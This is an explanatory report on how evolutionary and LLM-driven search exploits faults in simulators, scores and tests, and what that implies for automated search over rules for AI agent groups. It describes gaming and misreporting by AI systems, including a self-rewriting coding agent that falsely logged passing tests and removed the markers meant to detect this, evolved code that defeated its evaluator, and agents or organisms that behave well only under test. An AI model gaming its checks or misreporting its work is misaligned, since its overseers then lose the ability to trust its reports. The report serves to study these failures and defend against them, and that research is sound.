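# Evolved agents that exploit simulation bugs, and what they show about automated search for AI norms

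## How evolutionary search works, and what it means to search for norms

Evolutionary search is a way of solving problems by computer, loosely modeled on natural selection. A program makes a batch of candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of those, and repeats. Engineers have used it to design robots, electronic circuits and, as Mouret and Clune (2015) mention in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, antennas that NASA flew in space.

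Evolutionary search also has a common and long-standing failure, in which the winning candidate scores high because of a fault in the simulator, the score or the test, and does not do what its designers wanted. A way of scoring high that defeats the purpose of the score is called an exploit, or often "reward hacking" in the AI literature. In 2026 researchers began to apply evolutionary search to written rules of behaviour for groups of AI agents. This search may produce rules that rely on exploits, as searches over robot designs have produced such designs, and people may then put those rules to use.

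### One generation

Evolution happens wherever there is copying, variation and selection, even without living things. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) start from that point in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who run evolutionary searches. One example is a legged robot scored by how far it walks before it falls.

Suppose the robot exists only in a simulator, a program that calculates how its legs, its weight and the floor interact. The robot's genome is a list of twelve numbers that set when and how hard each joint swings. The search starts with four lists of random numbers, and the simulator runs each robot for ten seconds. One falls over on the spot, one drags itself 0.2 metres, and the other two cover 0.9 and 1.4 metres. A fitness function gives each trial a score, which the search uses to rank the candidates; here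 the score is the distance covered. The program deletes the two worst lists and copies the two best, changing one or two numbers in each copy at random (mutation). It could also have built a child from half of one parent's list and half of the other's (crossover). The two children cover 0.7 and 1.9 metres, so the best distance has risen by half a metre after one generation. Real searches repeat the same loop with larger populations and for far longer.

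Nothing in that loop represents walking. The program has one number for each candidate and no other information about what the designer had in mind. If the genome also sets the shape of the body, a robot that strides two metres and a robot that is two metres tall and topples forward get the same mark, and the program copies them equally readily. (The virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s did topple.)

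The loop can also get stuck. Suppose a shuffling gait covers two metres and a proper stride would cover ten, but a walker using any gait in between falls over. Selection discards the in-between gaits, so the stride never appears. The shuffle is a local optimum. Mouret and Clune call a problem "deceptive" when reaching a better solution requires passing through worse ones. The word here does not refer to agents misleading one another.

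### Search without a fixed target

Open-ended search has no fixed target such as distance, and keeps producing new candidates or new challenges. One version has no explicit fitness function. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves persist. Another version, Novelty Search, keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they perform well. According to Mouret and Clune, on problems with many dead ends it can do better than a search that selects for performance.

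Difference alone is a cheap thing to produce, since random noise is always different. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore define open-endedness through an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error about the item that appears at time T, after watching everything up to time t. The output is novel if for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error:

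E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if watching for longer always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system produces output that an observer finds both novel and learnable. A television showing static lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of static, nothing that follows is harder to predict. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer but is not learnable, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

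Many current systems combine the two kinds of search. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Each new version is scored on a fixed benchmark of programming tasks, but the system archives every version that can still edit code, including weak ones. A version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score, falls with the number of children it already has, and never reaches zero. Over 80 rounds, the agent went from solving 20% of the tasks in one benchmark to 50%, and it did better than a variant that always built on the latest version.

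This distinction affects how far anyone can trust a check. With a fixed score, we at least know in advance which direction the search is pushed. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that an open-ended system has no such known direction, and that an output rightly judged safe today is little evidence about later outputs, because by definition some of them will be harder to predict from what the observer knows today. This position paper shows by argument that such a check can stop being reliable, but it doesn't measure how often or how fast that happens.

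### Language models, islands and archives

Random changes work tolerably on a list of numbers but mostly break computer code. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) took a short program that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd or even, planted up to five bugs in it, and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and in 100,000 tries it never fixed all five. A small language model trained on records of programmers' edits could fix all five in one mutation.

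In LLM-driven evolution, a large language model (LLM) writes the variations. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this type, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, and OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the cycle in *AlphaEvolve*. A controller draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. The model proposes an edit, the controller applies it, and an evaluator runs and scores the new program. The result then goes back into the database. The user normally supplies the evaluator, which serves as the fitness function.

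The bug experiment suggests that replacing random mutation with a language model makes some exploits easier to find. Random mutation would almost never hit on an exploit that needs several coordinated changes, but a language model can make those changes together. The variation is also no longer neutral. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out that when selection is running, it is hard to tell whether candidates grow alike because the score favours them or because the model keeps writing the same sort of thing. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and found that runs using only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs with a cheaper model mixed in. They suspect that the weaker model's ideas, though poorer, added variety. So if ten searches all arrive at the same rule, the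 reason may be that the rule scores well or that the model tends to write it.

Designers have two standard ways to keep a population varied. The first is to divide it into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately, so that one stuck on a shuffling gait doesn't stop the others from improving. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, uses this method. It periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restocks each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands.

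The other device is Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best candidate of each type. For robots, the designer might define types by height and weight, with ten bands of each, giving a grid of 100 cells. The program picks a robot from the grid at random, mutates it, tests the child, and finds the cell that matches the child's height and weight. The child takes that cell if it is empty or if the child walks further than the robot already there. After enough rounds, the grid holds the best walker found for each combination of height and weight. Keeping different types also helps the search, because a gait that evolved on a heavy robot may suit a light one after a small change. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) reports a search like this in which a language model wrote the robots as Python programs, with distance as the score and height, width and mass as the dimensions of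 the grid. *RankEvolve* (2026) combines islands and grids in a search for document-retrieval algorithms. Each island has its own grid, and the top programs periodically migrate to neighbouring islands.

Neither device changes how candidates are scored. If toppling scores higher than walking at every height, MAP-Elites will fill the grid with the best toppler of each height. Variety makes a search less likely to settle early on a mediocre answer, but it doesn't stop the search from settling on a wrong answer that scores well.

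### Searching for norms

Here, a norm is a rule about how agents should behave, written in words or code and given to AI agents. A constitution is a set of norms, often in order of priority, included in the instructions of every agent in a group. Norm search is automated search over norms or constitutions that scores each candidate by how a simulated group does under it.

The procedure has one loop inside another. Imagine six language-model agents in a simple game where they collect wood for a common store. The starting constitution is "Share what you find." In the inner loop the agents read it and play fifty turns, and the program computes a score: wood in the store, minus a penalty for each fight. The outer loop shows the constitution and its score to a language model and asks for an improvement. The model proposes "Put wood in the store before doing anything else." A fresh group plays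 under the new rule, and if the score is higher, the new rule becomes a parent for further variations. Constitutional Evolution, the system that Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) present in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, works along these lines. In slightly simplified notation, they look for

C* = argmax over C of E[S(τ)], with τ drawn from p(τ | C)

Here C is a constitution and τ is one history of the group, from the first turn to the last. p(τ | C) is the distribution of histories that the agents and the simulator produce under C, and S assigns each history a number. Language models respond differently from run to run, so the search has to estimate the expected value by averaging S over a few trial runs.

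Each part of this can be wrong independently of the others, which gives three places where an exploit can get in.

The fault may lie in the score S, which then gives a high number to histories that the designer would reject on sight. The toppling robot is one example. Another would be a rule under which two strong agents keep the other four away from the trees, which produces plenty of wood and no fights but leaves four agents with nothing.

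The fault may lie in the simulator, so that p(τ | C) includes histories that could not happen in the setting it models. For example, a simulated robot's foot can sink into the floor between two time steps, and the physics program then corrects the overlap by throwing the robot forward. In the wood game, a bug might let an agent raise the counter repeatedly by taking a log out of the store and putting it back.

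The flaw may also lie in the test procedure, meaning the choice of trial runs and how the program carries them out. If the robot always starts from the same spot on the same floor, a memorised sequence of steps is enough to succeed. If the map never changes, "Go to the north-east corner" looks like a good general rule. A candidate may even be able to interfere with the measurement.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories, especially where a physical model supplies the score directly. One workable way to classify them is by the repair that would stop the exploit, which could be a different scoring formula, a corrected simulated world, or different and better-guarded trials.

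In a robot search, exploitation comes only from the search, in the limited sense that selection keeps whatever scores well. In a norm search, the agents living under the rules can also exploit them. These agents are language models that can read the rules, and they may follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose when the game gives them something to gain. They can do this even when a person wrote the rules and no search was involved. In the game that Kumar and colleagues built, the agent with the lowest contribution is eliminated every ten turns, so holding a rival back can help an agent as much as contributing more.

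When both parties are present, the outcome depends on the score. If the agents' cheating lowers the score, selection removes the rules that let them cheat. If cheating raises the score, selection keeps those rules, even though nobody planned it, and more searching makes the problem worse.

### Brittle norms and deceptive norms

A brittle norm works under the conditions used in the search but fails when they change. Without two restrictions, this definition would cover every rule. First, the change must be within the range of situations the rule is meant for, such as a new map, more agents, a different underlying model, or a newcomer who ignores the rules. Second, the failure must come from the rule itself and not from harder conditions. Suppose an evolved rule scores 0.8 on the map used in the search and 0.3 on new maps, while a plain hand-written rule scores 0.5 and 0.45. The evolved rule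 is brittle, because the plain rule's score fell only slightly on the same maps. If the plain rule had dropped to 0.2, the better explanation would be that the new maps are harder. Detecting brittleness requires a held-out test, which uses conditions that the search never used for selection.

A deceptive norm is one that scores well because agents mislead others, or one that looks acceptable in tests and works differently outside them. "Tell the other team the grove is empty" is an example of the first kind. An evaluator can check for it by blocking false messages and changing nothing else. If the advantage disappears, the lying was producing it. "Keep the peace while an observer is logged in" is an example of the second kind, which an evaluator can check for by holding the world constant and varying only the signs that a test is under way. Neither kind requires anyone to intend to deceive.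 The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues includes digital organisms, with nothing resembling a mind, that evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment.

The question is then whether selecting rules by their score in a simulated society produces brittle or deceptive norms more often than writing rules by hand does, and whether the available tests would catch those norms before anyone relied on them. Brittle and deceptive norms call for different tests. Lying to rivals may raise a rule's score on every map and with any number of agents, so a rule that depends on lying can score just as well in a held-out test.

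## Case reports of evolved agents exploiting their simulators

Researchers who run evolutionary searches have shared stories about exploits for decades, mostly by word of mouth. To record them, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received about 90 submissions, and kept 32 anecdotes covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected story became a co-author. The collection appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

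Many of the 32 are surprises but not exploits. One team wanted a six-legged robot to have a gait for any pattern of leg damage, so it ran MAP-Elites with types defined by the share of time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for "no foot ever touches the ground" would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A robot with six useless feet could use that gait, so it serves the purpose of the score, unlike the behaviors in the ten main cases below. Those cases are grouped by repair, as in the previous section, starting with faults that require correcting the simulated world.

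### Faults in the simulator

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints, and scored his swimmers by speed. Some of the fastest twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at speeds that real physics would not allow. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which takes the velocity and acceleration at one moment, treats them as constant for a short step of h seconds, and moves everything accordingly. The error is tiny for slow movements and much larger for fast ones. In the textbook case of a weight bobbing on a spring at ω radians per second, the true energy stays constant, while each Euler step multiplies the calculated energy by

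1 + (hω)²

With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight bobbing at 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy in a second. At 20 radians per second, or roughly three bobs a second, its energy grows fiftyfold in the same time. A twitching limb can gain energy from the same kind of error. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims patched the simulator and his creatures then evolved ways of moving that obey physics. The simulator's collision code was also faulty. Creatures evolved for jumping knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, and the resulting error threw them into the air. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a blooper reel that shows some of this cheating.

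Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to travel over the ground, and the previous section's example of a foot that sinks into the floor comes from this work. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their bottom cells sank into the ground during the long steps, and the repeated corrections made the robots vibrate and skim along without anything like a gait. In response, the team damped contact with the ground more heavily, raised the minimum body size, and adjusted how the time step was calculated. Lehman and colleagues report no further exploit.

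*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes evolving programs to control the brake that stops a landing aircraft. The aircraft weighs 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and catches a cable at 30 to 100 metres per second, and the program must set the brake pressure so that the plane stops smoothly, without harm to the plane, the brake or the pilot. Robert Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and this led to the discovery of a bug. The programs braked so violently that the force became too large a number for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore registered no stress and gave the programs a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues don't describe how the bug was fixed. Feldt's paper, which tests 80 evolved programs on 10,000 landings, warns that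 the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure", because every program in the search depends on it.

William Punch's case shows that one correction may not be enough. He worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow, football-shaped molecule. The search used their well-tested model of the forces between atoms to calculate each arrangement's energy, and it favoured low energies. It placed all the atoms at a single point. Nothing in the model ruled this out, presumably because no physicist would have proposed it. The physicists patched the model to prevent overlapping atoms, and Punch's team ran the search again. The new best arrangements also had very low energies, but they broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

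In the last of these cases, the "simulator" was a commercial arcade game. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games, scoring them by the game's own points. In each generation, their program made 798 altered copies of a network with 1.7 million weights and averaged the best 50 to produce the next network. One of the networks for Q\*bert, a game of hopping between platforms, completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. Instead of the game advancing to the second level, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The best earlier score was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. Neither group could explain the bug or reported a fix, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about it.

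The Q\*bert exploit was unreliable, so a quick check could miss it. Only one of the three main training runs on the game produced it, and that run showed it after five hours of training but not after one. Even then, the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games that began from slightly different positions.

### Faults in the score

Sims scored his walking creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that simply fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. The simulated physics was sound. When a 20-metre tower topples, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second over the trial without any control of the joints. Sims then had each creature settle into a resting position before scoring began, which removed the advantage of height, and walking evolved.

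Peter Krcah built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it sometimes produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. He then scored how far from the ground the block that started lowest got, so that a standing tower would score zero. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot, the only block that counted, swung high into the air. Measuring whichever block is lowest at each moment would have stopped this, since the head is near the ground while the foot is up. Lehman and colleagues do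 not record a third formula.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes altered versions of the code and scores each by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another project, the score limited the processor time programs could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. Lehman and colleagues write that better scoring rules and bans on certain behaviours "eventually" led to programs that worked, which suggests more than one round of changes, though they don't say how many.

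### Faults in the test

Another GenProg experiment used a sensible scoring formula, which compared a program's output with the correct answer stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The fix in this case is to keep candidates from accessing the answers.

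More often, the trials contain a pattern nobody intended. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied how a neural network can learn something new without losing what it learned before. Their networks encountered a series of objects, chose whether to eat each one, and received a reward or a punishment. In every generation, the experimenters randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so a network had to learn this during its own lifetime. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward, without sensing the object. Shuffling the order solved the problem, and Lehman and colleagues mention no new exploit afterwards.

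Charles Ofria's case took longer to solve. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, at high mutation rates. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster, and Ofria wanted to remove this advantage to study robustness to mutation on its own. He set the system to pause at each mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates should then never have risen, but after staying level for a while they began to climb.

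The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test, then copied themselves quickly in the main population. Ofria randomized the test inputs, keeping the same distribution as the real ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs them at random half the time has an even chance of looking slow during the test and surviving, and it can then outpace its parent in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism as soon as it outpaced its ancestors.

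Ofria's first exploit works like the rule "Keep the peace while an observer is logged in". The obvious fix is to make the test look like ordinary use, but that doesn't stop his second exploit, in which the organism doesn't need to respond to the test at all. Repeating the test would help, since an organism that performs the tasks half the time has only about one chance in a thousand of looking slow in ten separate tests. But one that performs them only 1% of the time would usually pass all ten, so repetition limits how often the hidden behaviour can occur without ruling it out.

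Trials in the real world can have the same weakness as trials in a simulator. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a physical, reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly on that chip at the temperature of his laboratory. It relied on the chip's manufacturing quirks. It worked less well when he switched off components that had no connection to the main circuit, apparently because of electromagnetic influence between the parts. Lehman and colleagues count this as a surprising but valid solution. The circuit would be useless in a product, however, and a test on several chips at several temperatures would have exposed the problem. A brittle norm would fail in the same way if it relied on the quirks of a single map or language model.

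### Agents that compete

Unlike the towers and the sorting program, agents living under a set of norms also have to deal with one another. Lehman and colleagues include one experiment of that sort. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, that earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Both were large red lights that the robots could tell apart only from close by. Each robot could also switch on a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, robots evolved to light up at the food, which guided others to it. Under competition, some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and rival robots then evolved to show blue at the poison. Others still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the rest couldn't see them. The robots did this without exploiting a bug, because they were scored in competition and misleading a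 rival helped a robot score higher.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment combines competition with a fault in the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network after each batch of games so that actions followed by reward become more likely. Unlike evolution, it has no population of candidates to copy and delete, but the pressure towards a higher score is similar. The setting is more open-ended than a fixed test because the agents play against each other, so the task changes whenever the opponents improve. Hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the reverse. The agents could also drag boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for touching them.

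After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and 10 million later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it across the floor into the shelter. The simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing, and a team that had stopped at 300 million games would have seen no sign of the fault.

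Nobody corrected the simulator, but the hiders began to lock every box before building. This was only a partial defence, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all, and the hiders' average reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that ran out of the play area behind boxes, although an agent that strayed too far outside it lost 10 points.

Varying the trials did not prevent box surfing. In the full game, the walls, boxes, starting positions and team sizes changed from one game to the next, and training went through all six stages of strategy, with box surfing as the fifth. When the researchers removed the walls, training reached only four stages, and when they also cut each team to one agent, it reached two. Shuffling had fixed the food-and-poison experiment because the fault there was in the order of the trials. Box surfing relied on a fault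 in the physics, which was the same in every layout, and the varied layouts gave the agents more to learn from.

In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect scattered food, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not move during the preparation phase, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This behaviour took 35 billion samples of training to emerge without a penalty, around 70 billion when hiders were penalised for standing near the outer wall after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when the penalty applied all the time. In the last case, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box. The penalty changed the score but left the hiders able to trap the seekers, so it delayed the behaviour and altered some details of the method without preventing it. It is debatable whether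 this counts as an exploit, since the food was safe, but it was not the skill that the researchers had set up the game to produce.

### How good the evidence is

These cases show that exploits occur across different programs and fields. They come from physics simulators, a chemistry model, code repair, a commercial game and a real chip, over more than twenty years, and later systems such as AlphaEvolve have produced exploits too. Someone repaired the fault in eight of the ten main cases, and in three of those eight (the carbon atoms, Krcah's jumpers and Ofria's organisms) the search then produced a new exploit. Of these three accounts, only Ofria's includes a later repair that held. One reason new exploits appear after repairs is that the highest-scoring exploit takes over the population, so nobody sees the lesser ones until it is gone.

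Three in eight can't be used to estimate how often repairs fail, because the organisers picked these cases for being good stories. We also can't tell from the collection how often evolutionary search produces exploits, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. If the 90 submissions came from 9,000 projects, 1% of projects had a surprise worth reporting, but if they came from 300, it was 30%. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in their field. They know the field well and may be right, but a call for anecdotes can't establish how common surprise is, and they suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran each of eight games three times and report bugs in only one game. That sample is too small to generalise from, and the games were finished commercial products, whereas a research simulator may be a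 first draft.

The collection probably also leaves out many exploits. Papers usually report the final, successful experiment and skip the failed attempts before it, and people forget them. Researchers are also more likely to notice exploits with large effects. Feldt became suspicious because his scores were nearly perfect, and Krcah because his had jumped tenfold. An exploit that raised a score by 5% in the middle of a long run would not have given anyone a reason to look. Unnoticed exploits are a greater worry for norm search than unreported ones, because it would be easy to accept a rule whose score was slightly inflated by a bug.

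The details of individual stories also deserve some caution, even though they are first-hand. In another trick from the Q\*bert work, the player jumps off the platform so that an enemy follows and dies. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a known bug that stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player does lose a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points to win it back. The simulator is faulty in the first account, whereas in the second the agent is following the rules of a badly balanced game. The accounts differ even though Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers. Similarly, Feldt's aircraft land on a runway in his own paper but on an aircraft carrier in the collection. The broad facts hold up, but a classification that depends on the exact mechanism can be wrong.

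Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in these exploits, because a search that exploits a fault also reveals it. They group several cases under the heading "unintended debugging". David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen, for example, noticed that evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they saw it whipping its elbow round to turn the whole robot by inertia, and realised that a change to the simulator had disabled the main motor. Some researchers have used this effect deliberately. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) proposes running an evolutionary search early in a software project to learn which inputs are difficult and what different requirements lead to.

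Debugging of this kind needs someone who can tell a fault from a success. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring the results by a standard criterion from geology. The scores were very high, and his team was delighted until an expert looked at the layouts and saw chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. Physicists can similarly see at once that atoms can't all sit on one point. It is less clear who would have the expertise to judge a rule for a society of AI agents, or what they could tell from a quick look.

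## Reports from evolutionary search with language models

Exploits are still common now that language models write the variations. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, on problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. The work led to several published papers, but the study lists exploits as a frequent failure. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

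### What the mathematicians met

In one experiment, a program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" means for it. If the task is to find as many points as possible that meet some condition, the evaluator might use the length of the returned list as the score. An ordinary list of 12 points has length 12, but a program that defines its own kind of list can make it report a length of 12 million. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but this exploit didn't require editing it, because the false length was part of the program's answer.

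The exploit requires two changes, a new definition and code that uses it, and neither helps without the other. A language model can write both in a single edit, as the bug-fixing experiment suggested.

Before launching a search, the mathematicians could test their set-up. In this stage, a critique agent looked for weaknesses in the scoring. The agent was a language model whose prompt listed exploits that the AlphaEvolve team already knew. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common exploits, but new ones still often appeared once the search was running. This is unsurprising, because the agent reviews the set-up once, against a list of past faults, and the search then tries thousands of programs on it. The study doesn't report how many exploits the agent caught or missed, and it describes tools of this kind as first attempts with limited evidence that they work.

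The mathematicians therefore relied on short trial runs. They started a search, checked the output, closed any loophole they found and started again, and let a search run for days only after several such rounds. They seldom read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. Instead, they looked at pictures of the points or graphs the programs had produced, from which an expert can often tell that an answer is invalid.

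### A rule that the evaluator did not check

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, report two exploits in enough detail to follow step by step. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word). This KV cache takes a lot of memory when the prompt is long, so engineers write eviction policies, which choose the tokens to keep. The team used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. They scored each policy by how accurately a model answered questions about a long text after the policy had discarded most of the cache, usually 83%.

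That score has no term for memory, so a policy that keeps everything gets the best possible result. The task assumes that every policy discards its share, but the evaluator did not check this.

In two of four runs, the winning policy kept every token in the cache. Its code ranked the tokens but left out the last step, cutting the list to the best ones. Both policies scored 95.6 points, about what the model scores with its full cache. The team restored the missing step, made the evaluator compare the number of tokens kept with the number allowed, and tested the two policies again. This time the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The new test required discarding 88% of the cache instead of 83%, which accounts for some of the drop, but the same change lowered the score of the team's own best policy by only about seven points.

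The second exploit came from a longer run of 1,500 rounds. Comments in the starting program marked the code that cuts the list as off limits, so that evolution would change only how the policy rated tokens. By round 1,073 the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 points, close to the team's best, but it did not keep that policy. By round 1,264 the top policy scored 95.6, because an edit had rewritten the protected code and removed the cut again. Poudel and colleagues then discovered that OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file, regardless of the comments, and that its standard prompt to the language model did not mention the boundary.

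Forgetting to shorten a list is an ordinary programming mistake, and the language model may well have made it by accident. The search then selected the faulty program because it scored best. The team noticed because the score matched the full-cache result, which no policy that discards 83% of the cache should reach. If a faulty policy had kept 30% of the cache instead of the allowed 17%, its score might have been only a few points too high, and the team could easily have mistaken it for a good idea.

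### Gains in the search and gains on test data

If scores vary at random from one trial to the next, a search can also favor candidates that were just lucky. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had this problem when they used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors for Google's main language model. The monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a request. They had to flag requests for help with cyberattacks without flagging ordinary coding questions. AlphaEvolve started from a standard design, the attention probe, and generated and scored about 2,500 variants.

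The team found that the search in that run closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and a perfect one. In the final comparison, which weighted the errors differently, test error fell by a little over a quarter, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues say that the evolved probes improved less on test data than they had expected from progress during the search, and they attribute this partly to noise. Training a probe starts from random numbers, and some starting points happen to suit the chosen score. They reduced the noise by training each variant several times before scoring it. Part of the gain was real, since the evolved design beat the starting one in more than 96% of their resampled comparisons. It performed about as well as a probe that the researchers had designed themselves.

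Results also differed widely between types of attack, which the average does not show. The search score included attacks buried in very long prompts, and the probe's miss rate on those fell from 88% to 5%. The score did not include jailbreaks, which are requests reworded to get past a model's defences. On a set of known jailbreaks, the starting probe missed 2.4%, the final evolved probe missed 11%, and a variant from early in the search missed 42%. The three probes were nearly equal on ordinary short attacks. The evolved probes are therefore brittle in the sense used for norms, because the starting probe coped well with the same jailbreaks. But on another set of disguised attacks that the search had never used, the final evolved probe missed 28% and the starting probe 43%. Performance on attacks outside the score thus improved in some cases and worsened in others, and nobody could have predicted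 which from the score. Each figure comes from one selected training run per design, and another run might give a different result.

The clearest exploit arose in a companion search, where the team used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a model that disguises harmful requests, so as to test the defences. In early runs, some evolved instructions produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted the missing responses as successes. The team reduced the problem by counting them as failures instead. Deleting the answer files had worked in much the same way for GenProg. Kramár and colleagues say that surprising failures like this were common. They recommend starting with short runs and checking measures that the search is not optimising before any long run.

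### Who finds the exploit

Two systems from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, have produced exploits, which were discovered in different ways. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's May 2025 account of its self-rewriting coding agent, first gives evidence that the agent's gains generalized. Improvements found while the agent ran on one language model also helped when it ran on two others, and a version evolved only on Python tasks got better at tasks in Rust, C++ and Go.

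The same account describes two kinds of false report. In some cases the agent falsely logged that it had run tests on its code and that the code had passed. It later read this log and went on as if its changes worked. This did not require a fault in the benchmark. The researchers then scored versions on how well they avoided such invented results, and asked the system to improve the score. Many of its changes did address the problem, but some versions removed the markers used to detect invented results, against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score. Sakana AI says that it caught this easily because the archive records every change to every version.

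As in the KV-cache study, a written prohibition failed to protect part of the program. However, Sakana's researchers had told the system to leave the markers alone, whereas OpenEvolve's standard prompt never mentioned the protected region.

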